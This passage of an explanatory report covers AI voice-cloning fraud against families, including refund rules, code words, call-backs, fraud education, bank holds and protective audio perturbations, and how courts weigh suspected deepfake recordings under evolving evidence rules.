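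The EU has chosen a narrower rule. In November 2025, negotiators agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation that will require refunds when a fraudster poses as the customer's own bank, provided the customer reports the fraud to the police and the bank. A bank may also be liable in other cases if it lacked the fraud controls the regulation requires.

| What happens | UK refund rule | EU impersonation rule |
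|---|---|---|
| A parent makes a domestic transfer after hearing a cloned child | Covered, up to £85,000 | Not covered |
| A consumer makes a domestic transfer after a call from a fake bank employee | Covered, up to £85,000 | Covered |
| A large company pays on a cloned executive's orders | Not covered | Not covered |
| A parent hands cash to a courier | Not covered | Not covered |

British customers have stronger protection when a criminal sets up a direct debit in their name. Friends Against Scams, a campaign run by National Trading Standards, warns that criminals use cloned voices to do this. The customer never agreed to the payment, and the banks' Direct Debit Guarantee provides a full refund with no £85,000 limit.

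In the first three months of the British refund rule, victims recovered 86% of the money lost in cases it covered, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. Whether the rule prevents fraud is less clear. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counted 20% fewer cases of customers tricked into making payments in 2024 than in 2023, but losses fell by only 2%, to about £451 million. The rule was in force for less than three months of 2024, so it can't explain much of either change, and the figures don't separate frauds that used a cloned voice from the rest.

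## What should a family rely on?

A family should rely on calling the relative back on a number it already has, and on a rule that nobody sends money before talking to a second person. A code word is a useful extra, but no published study seems to have tested whether code words stop these frauds. Fraud education helps a little. Some software alters recordings to make the voice harder to clone, but attackers can often undo the changes.

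### Minutes to decide

Suppose a woman answers a call from an unknown number and hears her grandson crying. He says he has hurt somebody in a car accident and is using a borrowed phone. A lawyer comes on the line and wants bail money within the hour. The grandson begs her not to tell his parents, which discourages her from calling the people most likely to know where he is.

| Measure | What she must do during the call | How it can fail |
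|---|---|---|
| Code word | Remember to ask, and refuse excuses | The real grandson forgets it, or the caller has learned it |
| Personal question | Think of one whose answer isn't online | The caller has looked it up, or is too "upset" to answer |
| Call-back | Hang up on a crying relative | The grandson doesn't answer |
| Second person | Break a promise of secrecy | Nobody answers, or nobody knows where he is |
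| Hold by the bank | Nothing | The bank notices nothing unusual |

In *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025) held group discussions with 37 people aged 70 to 94 in the north-eastern United States. Many already used family code words or rang relatives to check a story. The researchers point out that a code word or question helps only if the person first suspects the call, which better clones make less likely. A family can avoid this problem by agreeing to call back after any urgent demand for money, however convincing the caller is.

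Some participants had grandchildren who told them to let unknown callers leave a message. This kept fraudsters away, but it made people miss urgent medical calls. The advice wouldn't help if a fraudster displayed a grandchild's number.

Officials mostly recommend the measures in the table. The FBI notice *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) suggests agreeing on a secret word, and hanging up to verify who is calling. It also suggests listening closely to the caller's tone and choice of words. This last suggestion is the weakest, because listeners in experiments often misjudged cloned voices even when they knew to expect them.

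### How good is a code word?

A code word is a secret that the family agrees on in advance, and a caller who claims to be a relative in trouble has to say it. A perfect copy of a relative's voice doesn't help a thief who doesn't know the word. Los Angeles County's consumer department advises asking for the code word before doing anything else (LA County DCBA, 2023).

The word has the same weaknesses as a password. Anyone who overhears it can use it later, and a thief who takes over a relative's messaging account may find it in the family chat. A thief could also call the grandson first, using a clone of his grandmother's voice, and ask him to remind her of the word. The person who receives a call should never say the word, even to help a caller who is struggling to remember it, and the family should change it after each use.

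Forgetting the word is probably the bigger problem. A family may agree on one and not need it for ten years, and the person who has to remember it may be injured or terrified. Rehearsing it should help. The Spokesman-Review's *Should you have a family ‘safe word’ against AI voice-spoofing scams?* describes a security executive, Dan Woods, who has done this with his daughters, though he admits he is "a little over the top" about safety.

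A fraudster can use the same excuse by saying "I'm hurt, I can't think." Suppose again, with invented numbers, that a family gets 50 genuine calls for help for every cloned one, that 30% of genuine callers can't give the word, and that 2% of fraudsters have learned it.

| Caller | Gives the word | Doesn't give it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 genuine callers | 35 | 15 |
| 1 clone | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Share of callers who are clones | 1 in 1,751 | 1 in 16 |

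The right word is strong evidence that the caller is genuine, but a missing word is much weaker evidence of fraud. An unknown number and a demand for secret payment would make fraud far more likely than 1 in 16, but the grandmother still shouldn't just hang up and forget about it. If she accepts the excuse half the time, though, the clone's chance of success is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51, or 51%

She can avoid this choice by treating a missing word as a reason to call back.

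The evidence for code words consists of advice and opinion. In *You Creep! It Really Worked!*, a small study that placed calls in cloned familiar voices, participants saw code words as the only immediate defense against such calls, but the published summary reports no test of one. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word* says a safe word can stop AI scams "in their tracks", but no one has shown this. A useful experiment would have families agree on a word, then test them several months later with both genuine and cloned calls for help. It would need to count how many real relatives failed the check, as well as how many clones did.

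### Questions, call-backs and a second person

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) puts more weight on calling back. Its *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* first advises people to hang up, or say they will call right back, and then call a number they know is right. For people who don't feel able to hang up, the agency suggests asking a question that only the real person could answer, such as "What kind of dog do you have?"

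A question about the family dog is a poor example, because many people post pictures of their dogs. The FTC itself warns that callers may have gathered personal details from social media or a relative's hacked email. Its other example, where the person spent last Thanksgiving, has the same weakness if anyone posted photos of the meal. A better question is about something recent, trivial and unrecorded, like the book recommendation that exposed the caller at Ferrari. Such a question is hard to think of while a child is crying, so it helps to have one ready.

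One woman in the discussions run by LaRubbio and colleagues told a caller that she had three grandsons and asked which one he was. He hung up. Her question worked because she didn't name any of them and the caller knew little about the family. A caller who had cloned a particular grandson's voice would know his name.

Unlike a code word, questions don't require anyone to agree on anything beforehand. But both keep the victim talking to the fraudster, who can plead, get angry or put the "lawyer" back on. A call-back ends that pressure. The victim also no longer has to judge the caller, and only has to find out whether the grandson answers his own phone and says he is fine.

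If the relative doesn't answer, the FTC advises calling another relative or a friend, even if the caller demanded secrecy. One participant in the discussions planned to ask the caller who else in the family knew, and then ring those people herself. She would need to use numbers she already had. In the DeStefano and Brightwell cases, other people exposed the fraud by finding the daughter.

A second person also hasn't heard the crying, so they may think more clearly. Someone who lives alone could choose this person in advance and keep their number by the phone. If the call is real, the grandson may be annoyed that his grandmother told his parents about the accident, but a family can agree beforehand not to take offense at checking.

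### Does fraud education help?

Several experiments have tested whether warnings make people harder to defraud, though they didn't involve cloned voices. The strongest evidence comes from *Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment run with the US Postal Inspection Service. The researchers randomly assigned 2,253 people who had already fallen for a mail scam to receive warnings by post or nothing. Over the next four months, the warnings reduced the share who responded to another mail scam by five percentage points.

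That is one fewer repeat victim for every 20 people who got the warnings. The reported p-value of 0.029 implies a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be anywhere from 0.5 to 9.5 points.

Repeated mailings seem to work better than a single letter. *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024), an earlier summary of the experiment, reports that one letter cut the rate of revictimization by 8.6%, while the letter and five more mailings, two weeks apart, cut it by 22.4%. These are presumably relative reductions, since the later paper gives the effect as five percentage points. The researchers measured actual behavior rather than stated intentions by checking return addresses on mail to scammers that inspectors had intercepted, so a victim who answered a scam by phone wouldn't appear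 in the figures.

An older experiment is closer to a family emergency call because it used the phone. According to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, volunteers at a call centre run by AARP, an American organisation for older people, warned past victims of telemarketing scams. The researchers later tried a mock phone scam on them. According to the summary by Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud*, the warning increased resistance two to four weeks later, particularly to the scheme people had been warned about.

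In an experiment by Burke and colleagues, a representative sample of American adults took short online lessons and then judged real and fraudulent investment offers. The lessons made people less willing to put money into the frauds without putting them off investing in general. According to the journal version, *Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?*, the effect lasted at least three months, but only if people got a reminder. Some evidence suggested that the lessons most helped financially sophisticated people, who may not be the ones who most need help.

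Other studies provide less evidence about what people do under pressure. *Multimodal anti fraud education improves cognitive emotional and behavioral engagement* (2025) found that videos worked better than text for 220 people aged 60 and over, but it measured understanding and intentions. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, researchers posed as an invented government agency and contacted older people about a supposed breach of their retirement accounts. Most (68.5%) didn't engage, but 16.4% engaged without showing scepticism, and nearly three-quarters of those gave personal information, or about one in eight of everyone contacted. Awareness of scams was one of the factors linked to vulnerability, but this doesn't prove that teaching people about scams would protect them.

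These results suggest that a family should talk about this particular fraud, including the crying and the demand for secrecy, and bring it up again every few months. A general warning will probably help less. Even a good warning may fail when a grandmother fears that her grandson is hurt, a kind of fear that investment offers and prize letters don't cause.

### Help from the bank

If the victim hasn't called a second person, a bank employee can act as one. AARP's online course BankSafe teaches bank staff to recognise and stop financial exploitation of older customers. In a 2018 trial with 1,816 employees at 82 institutions, Virginia Tech researchers compared trained staff with an untrained control group. Over six months, the trained group saved customers 12 times as much money per participant as the control group, according to AARP.

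In Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report*, trained staff saved 16 times as much money in total as untrained staff and reported exploitation at four times the rate. The summaries give no dollar amounts, and a few large cases could account for most of the difference in savings. Trained employees may also have recorded successes that untrained ones didn't mention. The trial is still good evidence that staff can stop some of these payments, but it doesn't show how many cloned-voice frauds they would catch.

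Employees also need permission to act. In 2016, American states began adopting a model law that lets brokers and investment advisers delay a suspicious payment from an older client's account, typically for 15 to 25 days, and call a "trusted contact" the client has named. *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022) used states' different adoption dates to estimate the law's effect. According to Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*, the main result was a 15% fall in reported abuse, with the largest drop among socially isolated people.

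Carlin and colleagues also found a fall in financial crimes against older people in FBI data, which suggests that the drop in reports wasn't only due to advisers reporting less. But these figures cover every kind of abuse, including theft by relatives and carers. Part of the effect probably came from relatives who held back because they knew an adviser might notice, which wouldn't deter a stranger phoning from another country.

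About half the states also had hold laws for ordinary banks by January 2025. The ABA Foundation, the charitable arm of the American Bankers Association, surveyed 158 banks for *State ‘Hold’ Laws and Elder Financial Exploitation Prevention*. Forty-two banks that had used such a law answered questions about its effects. Of these, 43% said it had been useful in preventing exploitation, and a third said it was too early to tell. Forty-five percent of the banks reported negative customer reactions to the delays, and 17% said that a customer had closed an account.

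In the same survey, 47% of the banks using holds had notified a customer's trusted contact. If a bank or broker offers the option, naming a trusted contact is among the most practical things a family can do, because the victim doesn't have to remember anything during the call. It works only if the payment looks unusual enough for somebody to stop it.

### Can people protect the recordings they publish?

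Researchers have tried to prevent cloning with protective perturbations, which are small changes to a recording that make the voice harder to copy. A person would use software to add them to a video's soundtrack before posting the video. Listeners should hear almost no difference, but a voice cloned from the recording should not sound like the speaker.

Many of these methods attack the voiceprint that cloning software makes from its reference recording. For a recording x, the protection looks for a change Δ that makes

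similarity(voiceprint of x + Δ, voiceprint of x)

as low as possible while keeping Δ hard to hear. Some methods push the voiceprint towards that of another person. Others make the recording useless for training a cloning model.

Software that alters recordings to prevent voice cloning can work well if the files aren't processed afterward. *De-AntiFake* (2025) found that when the protection software had full access to the cloning model, every protection tested cut the share of clones that passed speaker verification to below 20%. But that share rose significantly when the researchers first cleaned the recordings with software that removes the protective changes.

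Abbasihafshejani, Sakib and Jadliwala (2026), in *VocalBridge*, tested removing protection more widely, with five protections, six cloning programs and three speaker verification systems. Their software learned to turn protected speech back into something close to the original without a clean recording of the victim. They counted how many samples rejected because of the protection were accepted after cleaning. Help Net Security's *Voice cloning defenses are easier to undo than expected* puts the average at 28% to 45%. The table shows the paper's results for the stronger version of the software, with an average for ECAPA-TDNN calculated from the paper's detailed figures.

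| Protection | Acceptance restored, average of three systems | Acceptance restored, ECAPA-TDNN only |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-VC | 45% | 44% |
| POP | 36% | 33% |
| GAN-ADV | 33% | 25% |
| AntiFake | 32% | 26% |
| SafeSpeech | 29% | 16% |

More than half of the blocked samples therefore stayed blocked, so protection still makes a thief's work harder. But a thief can usually try several recordings. Abbasihafshejani and colleagues also tested a protection adapted to their removal software using full details of how that software worked. One verification system still accepted more than 75% of the clones made from recordings the software had cleaned.

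None of these figures shows whether a relative would be fooled. In a listening test with 27 people, about three-quarters of the ratings for cleaned and cloned speech were average or better, but the listeners judged the quality of the speech, not whose voice it was.

Newer protections may do better. *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) describes a faster method, published nine months after VocalBridge, so the results above don't cover it. But Pal, Juvela and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Protection against Deepfakes in Speech*, explain why the problem is hard. Compression and noise can weaken the protection before a thief does anything. Some new cloning models don't make a separate voiceprint, so a change designed to corrupt one may not affect them. As with a watermark, nobody can strengthen the protection in files that are already public.

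Most people can't rely on keeping their voices off the internet. The FBI and ADM+S, an Australian research centre, both recommend limiting recordings where possible. But teachers, salespeople and anyone who speaks at meetings may appear in recordings that other people control, and friends post videos of birthday parties. Even a voicemail greeting may be long enough to clone, and a thief can also ring someone and record the answer.

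The person who would have to keep their voice offline is usually not the one who loses the money. To protect his grandmother, a grandson would have to remove his own videos and persuade his friends and school to remove theirs. Making his accounts private takes little effort and removes the easiest source of recordings, but other people may still have copies they saved earlier.

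## What should a court rely on?

A court should rely mainly on a recording's history: who made it, on which device, who has kept it since, and whether phone records and witnesses support it. Someone who recognises the voice can help rule out a different speaker but not a clone. A detector's result is useful supporting evidence, but its meaning depends on how likely a forgery was before the test.

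Unlike a bank employee or a grandmother, courts have months to decide and can order people to hand over phones, files and account records.

### Two ways to be wrong

A court can accept a fake as genuine, or dismiss a genuine recording as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what wrongdoers gain from the second error. The more people know about voice cloning, the easier it is for someone to deny what they really said.

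Few federal judges in the United States have faced either problem. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed them in January 2026. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that 931 judges (45%) replied, and 15 of them said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Most of the 15 had seen this once.

The survey counts challenges, so it misses any fake that nobody questioned. One judge who responded described such a case in Texas. A confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to someone's indictment. The government later dropped the case, and the deception came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established whether AI produced the material.

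Lawyers' professional duties may keep some fakes out of court. Starling Lab (2026) reports that Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, knows of no case in which a lawyer knowingly offered a deepfake as evidence. But clients can deceive their lawyers, and many people in state courts have no lawyer.

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, the plaintiffs represented themselves and submitted video of a supposed witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed a flat voice, lips that didn't match the words, and movements that repeated. In September 2025 she found that the plaintiffs had submitted fabricated evidence, and she dismissed their whole case. An audio recording would have lacked the visual clues.

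*Huang v. Tesla* shows the opposite problem. Walter Huang died in 2018 when his Tesla crashed while its Autopilot driver-assistance system was on. His family wanted to question Elon Musk about public statements on the system's safety, including one he made on stage in 2016. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk couldn't remember the details and that, like many public figures, he was the subject of deepfakes. In a tentative ruling in April 2023, Judge Evette Pennypacker called the deepfake argument "deeply troubling" and ordered Musk to answer questions under oath for up to three hours. Tesla settled the case a year later, so no jury considered the recordings.

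Judges can already exclude unsupported claims of fakery. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) cites two examples. In *United States v. Peterson*, an appeals court agreed that a defendant could not show jurors how easy it is to fake a text message without connecting the demonstration to the messages in his case. In *Lee v. City of Troy*, a judge overturned a judgment for the defendant because defence counsel had told the jury, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

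But judges don't always stop lawyers from suggesting, without support, that a recording is fake. Audrey Mitchell, then a law student at Berkeley, describes a trial in which the court let the defence ask a government agent whether AI had manipulated a video. When asked, the defence lawyer couldn't offer any support for the theory. Jurors might remember such a question even if the agent answers it well.

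### Recognising the voice in court

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a), a party that offers a recording must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. The judge doesn't have to be convinced that the recording is genuine. If the party meets this low threshold, the jury normally decides whether to believe the recording.

Rule 901(b)(5) lets a witness meet the threshold by identifying the voice. The witness needs no training but must have heard the voice at some time in circumstances that linked it to the speaker. For example, a man's former wife could listen to a threatening voicemail and identify him as the caller.

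The former wife's evidence helps rule out that another man left the message, but it does little to rule out a clone. In Barrington and colleagues' listening experiment, the typical listener was about nine times more likely to recognise the real speaker than to mistake a similar-sounding stranger for them, but only 1.2 times more likely than to accept a clone as the speaker. She should do better than those listeners, who didn't know the speakers, but nobody has shown that familiarity reliably protects people from being fooled by a clone.

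A neighbouring rule, 901(b)(6), is less vulnerable to voice cloning. It allows a party to authenticate a phone conversation with evidence that someone dialled the number assigned to a particular person and that circumstances show this person answered. The identification depends partly on the number the caller chose to dial, as it does in a call-back.

### The Pikesville recording

In January 2024, a recording spread online of what sounded like Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, making racist and antisemitic remarks. The school district put him on leave, and he received threats.

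Two forensic analysts examined the recording for the police. One, at the University of Colorado Denver, found traces of AI-generated speech with added background noise. The other, Hany Farid, then at the University of California, Berkeley, concluded that somebody had spliced several recordings together. They agreed that the recording was not authentic, which cleared Eiswert, but they couldn't tell from the sound who had made it.

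Through ordinary police work, investigators linked Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, to the email account that first sent the recording. They also found that he had used the school's network to search for AI tools. He had a motive, because Eiswert had been looking into a suspicious payment that Darien had authorised.

In April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea to a charge of disturbing school operations, which meant he accepted a conviction without admitting guilt. He received four months in jail. Because there was no trial, neither analyst had to defend a method under cross-examination.

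### The Manipur tapes

India's Supreme Court has had a much harder time with recordings of a voice resembling that of N. Biren Singh, the former chief minister of the state of Manipur. The speaker appears to claim a part in starting the ethnic violence that broke out there in May 2023. A human rights trust from the Kuki community, one of the two sides in the violence, asked the court to order an independent investigation. The state government said the recordings were doctored.

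The trust submitted a report from Truth Labs, a private forensic laboratory, which gave a 93% probability that the voice was Singh's. In February 2025 the court asked for a report from a government laboratory, and Singh resigned within days. The court later turned to the National Forensic Sciences University, which in November 2025 reported signs of tampering in the clips and called them unfit for voice comparison. In January 2026, after learning that the university had received only parts of the recording, the court ordered it to examine the full version, which is about 48 minutes long.

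Both reports could be right, even though they seem to conflict. Truth Labs was asked whose voice it was, while the university's finding concerned the state of the files. Both reports would be consistent with genuine clips cut from a longer recording, but also with clips assembled from a clone, because a good clone would match Singh's voice.

Another problem with the 93% figure is that the analyst has to assume how likely the voice was to be Singh's before comparing the voices. That depends on who had access to him, who had a reason to forge the tape and where the tape came from, which are questions for the court to decide.

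### Same speaker, different speaker or clone?

Many forensic scientists avoid this problem by reporting a likelihood ratio. For a disputed recording and a known sample of the suspect's voice, it is usually

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | same speaker) / P(evidence | different speaker)

If the evidence is a similarity score from speaker verification software, the examiner collects pairs of recordings from the same person and pairs from different people. The examiner then finds what share of each kind produces a score like the one in the case, and divides the same-person share by the different-person share. In a 2021 consensus statement, Geoffrey Morrison and other forensic scientists said that examiners should validate a system on recordings made in conditions like those of the case. For a phone call from a moving car, that means using similar calls.

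This formula leaves out a third explanation, that software produced the voice. The table gives invented figures for a disputed recording with a similarity score between 0.65 and 0.70.

| Explanation | Share of such pairs scoring 0.65 to 0.70 | Likelihood ratio for "same speaker" against it |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect spoke | 20% | – |
| Another person spoke | 0.01% | 2,000 |
| Software cloned the suspect | 20% | 1 |

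An expert who considered only whether the suspect or another person had spoken could truthfully testify that the score was 2,000 times more probable if it was the suspect. A jury might take that as near proof that he spoke, although the score can't distinguish him from a clone of his voice at all.

The examiner can put both alternatives in the denominator, much as Tan and colleagues did for calls to a bank:

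likelihood ratio = 0.20 / [(1 − c) × 0.0001 + c × 0.20]

Here c is the probability, if the suspect didn't speak, that the voice is a clone and not another person.

| Value of c | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 95 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 50% | 2 |

Even a 1% allowance for cloning reduces the likelihood ratio by about 95%. The examiner has no scientific basis for choosing this allowance, which depends on the rest of the case. Giving the court two ratios would be clearer, one comparing the claimed speaker with another speaker and one comparing the claimed speaker with a clone, with an explanation that the second needs different evidence.

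### What is a detector's result worth?

A detector addresses the second comparison. If it misses 1% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of real speech, the likelihood ratio when it flags a recording is

0.99 / 0.01 = 99

If the detector classes the recording as cloned, the court multiplies its starting odds of cloning by this ratio. If it thought there was one chance in 100 that the recording was a clone, the starting odds were 1 to 99. Multiplying by 99 makes them 1 to 1, so the recording is as likely to be genuine as cloned. If the detector classes the recording as human, the court divides the odds by 99 instead.

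| Chance of a clone before the test | After a "synthetic" result | After a "human" result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 92% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 99% | 1% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 8% |

The first row might apply to a police interview recorded on a sealed system and attended by two people. A positive result should prompt a closer look, but the recording would still probably be genuine. The last row might apply to an anonymous clip that appeared the day before an election and contradicts the speaker's known movements. A negative result would make that clip much more credible without removing all doubt.

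A likelihood ratio of 99 is realistic only if the detector's error rates hold for the recording in dispute. Neural Defend's detector missed 42.4% of clones replayed through a loudspeaker and wrongly flagged 0.63% of real speech. At those rates, a "synthetic" result would still multiply the odds of a clone by about 91, but a "human" result would divide them by only 2.3. A "human" result for a whole file would also be almost useless for ruling out a change to a single word.

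Parties can also shop around. With ten detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of real speech, and whose mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one flags a genuine recording is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

Real detectors probably make some of the same mistakes, which would lower that figure. A party might still show the court only the result it likes, so judges should ask for the results of every test the party ran.

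How sure a court must be depends on the kind of case. In a civil case, the party with the burden of proof must usually show that its claim is more likely than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so it is hard to convict someone of creating a fake when the only evidence is a detector's result. In New Hampshire's first deepfake prosecution, a jury acquitted the influencer Jaxen Cole. *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) presents the verdict as a sign of how hard it is to prove that content is AI-generated.

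### Do detectors qualify as expert evidence?

When an expert relies on a detector in a US federal court, Rule 702 requires the party calling the expert to show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, judges have also considered whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has a known error rate and whether other specialists accept it.

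Published error rates for the best speech detectors are below 1% on large collections of recordings, but a judge needs the error rate for recordings like the one in dispute, which may be a compressed voice message in a language that few tests cover. Neural Defend's detector, for example, often flagged real Polish speech as fake, so its overall accuracy would be poor support for calling a Polish voicemail fake.

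Detector results are also hard to check because most vendors don't disclose their training data, and a company that updates its online service may be unable to reproduce an earlier result. An expert can partly make up for this by running the same version of the detector on matching recordings that are known to be real or cloned, then giving the other side the files and scores.

Human examiners have difficulties too. PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026) reports that Farid, who analysed the Pikesville recording and helped run the listening experiment with Barrington, has come to doubt his abilities as deepfakes improve. Brinsa reports that in October 2026 Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told federal rule-makers she did not believe a scientific method would exist to detect AI images. Her remark was about images, and speech detectors are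 doing well for now, but they also have to keep up with improving generators.

The rules are less clear when no expert testifies. A police officer could upload a voicemail to a detection website and testify that the site rated it 98% likely to be fake. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argues that existing rules mostly suffice for AI evidence but leave a gap here, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). In his example, an officer testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit, and no rule squarely prevents that testimony.

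Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. It comes from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes for the federal courts. The version of May 2026, which Furman's report prints, applies when a party offers the output of AI without an expert, and the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony. The party would have to show that the output

- will help the judge or jury
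- rests on sufficient facts or data
- comes from reliable principles and methods
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

This would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system works. In "exceptional circumstances" a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. In its draft note, the committee tells judges to consider whether the system's tests resembled the case at hand, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether someone could reproduce the result. Few commercial speech detectors would do well on all of these points.

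Proposed Rule of Evidence 707 has divided lawyers. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish an earlier version, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer. The American College of Trial Lawyers supports the rule as a way to stop parties from using AI to avoid the safeguards that apply to human experts. The American Bar Association calls it redundant, according to Lexvisio (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that it would do harm by letting in more unreliable testimony. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that kind of objection by pointing out that "the status quo already allows" AI evidence without an expert, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

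Roth has the better argument on the revised text, because that text presumes an expert is necessary and the current rules don't. But the committee decided in May 2026 not to publish the revision for comment yet. That month, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

### A rule for suspected fakes

Rule 707 deals with evidence that a party openly presents as AI output. *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) distinguishes this from evidence that one side suspects is a deepfake. The committee has drafted a two-step Rule 901(c) for suspected deepfakes.

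A party claiming that generative AI fabricated a recording must present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". Saying that it might be fake isn't enough. If the challenger does so, the party offering the recording must persuade the judge that it is "more likely than not authentic". The challenger must normally give notice before the trial.

If a man's former wife identified a voicemail as his, her testimony would probably get it admitted under the present rule. Under the draft, he could produce phone records showing that he made no call that evening, and she would then need stronger evidence than her recognition of his voice. The committee explains in its note that testimony from a witness with knowledge of a recording will not ordinarily be enough at this second step, because the witness may honestly mistake a deepfake for a real recording.

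That reasoning applies to a witness who only recognises a voice. It applies less well to one who took part in the conversation, because a clone can't make her believe she was in the room. She could be lying, but judges and juries have always had to assess that. The committee could improve the note by distinguishing between the two kinds of witness.

Delfino (2025), a law professor, proposed moving the decision on authenticity from the jury to the judge. Judges can explain their reasons and exclude a recording before jurors hear it, which matters because jurors may not be able to disregard a shocking voice when instructed to. But judges, like jurors, have no special ability to recognize cloned voices. If a judge wrongly excludes a genuine recording, the jury never hears it and can't correct the mistake.

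A September 2026 memo by Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, lists facts that could support a challenge. According to Brinsa, they include missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, unexplained edits, the absence of the original file, gaps in custody, and outside evidence that contradicts the recording. Some of these are common in genuine recordings. A voice message forwarded on WhatsApp may have lost its metadata, and the original file may be gone because the sender replaced the phone. If judges treated those two facts as enough, the first step would stop few challenges. A contradiction with phone records is much stronger evidence that a recording is fake.

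The draft also covers only generative AI. It would not apply to a real interview that a forger rearranged in ordinary editing software, although the harm would be the same and the court might be unable to tell which method the forger used. The committee has asked for advice on whether to cover all AI, but even that might leave out simple edits made without AI.

The committee is waiting mainly because courts have seen so few disputes, but it wants to keep a draft rule ready in case that changes. Accounts differ on what the judges in the survey wanted. Starling Lab reports that only five of the 15 judges who had experience with a deepfake challenge thought rule changes were worth considering, while the law firm Baker Botts writes that "a majority favored a rule". The two sources may be counting different groups. After the committee discussed deepfakes again in Boston on 15 October 2026, Rule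 901(c) was still an unapproved working draft. Law360, in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project.

### State rules and other countries

States have not agreed on an approach. Louisiana passed a law in 2025 that requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before offering it. Lawyers are best placed to ask a client where a recording came from, but the law wouldn't apply to plaintiffs without a lawyer, like those in *Mendones*. In January 2025 the Utah Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence (2025) listed its own Rules 707 and 901 as "In draft".

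Canada has so far relied on its existing law. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes guidance the council published in 2026. Under the guidance, judges should decide a claim of fakery on the rest of the evidence, neither accepting it because the technology exists nor dismissing it without consideration. One of the council's examples is *R. v. Medow*, in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

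Ontario is also writing specific rules for civil cases. In *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, Wilbur (2026) reported in early November that the draft covered deepfakes and that the text was due that month.

India's evidence law, in force since July 2024, requires most electronic records to come with a certificate that includes the file's hash. This makes later changes easy to detect. The requirement wouldn't have settled the Manipur dispute, because a hash can't show what happened to a recording before someone calculated the hash.

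### Checking a recording's history

The most useful evidence is usually evidence a forger couldn't control. Anyone can clone a voice at home, but planting a matching call in a phone company's records is much harder.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Original phone and file | When the phone saved the recording, and whether another app created it | That the sound came from a person and not a loudspeaker |
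| Hash taken when police seized the phone | Nobody has changed the file since | That nobody changed it earlier |
| Record of who held the file | Who had an opportunity to alter it | That they didn't |
| Phone company's records | Whether a call took place, and for how long | What anyone said |
| Testimony from someone in the conversation | What that person heard directly | That the witness is honest |
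| A trusted signed record | The file hasn't changed since signing | That a human spoke |

Comparing a recording with other evidence can expose a fake that sounds perfect. If a recording of a phone call lasts eight minutes but the phone company logged a three-minute call, the difference needs an explanation. Proof that the supposed speaker was on a plane at the time would be strong evidence against the recording, however convincing the voice.

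The background of a recording can also help. Equipment near mains electricity often picks up a faint hum at 50 or 60 hertz. The exact frequency drifts slightly but constantly, and the drift is the same across a power grid. An examiner can compare the hum with a log from the grid to estimate the recording's date and time, or look for a jump in the hum where somebody cut the recording. The method often fails on phone recordings, because the hum may be too weak or compression may have removed it.

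A forger who owns the phone is the hardest case. He could play a clone through a loudspeaker and record it with an ordinary app, which would produce an original file with the right timestamp and an unbroken chain of custody. The court would then have to rely on evidence outside his control, such as the location of the supposed speaker's phone.

### Who pays?

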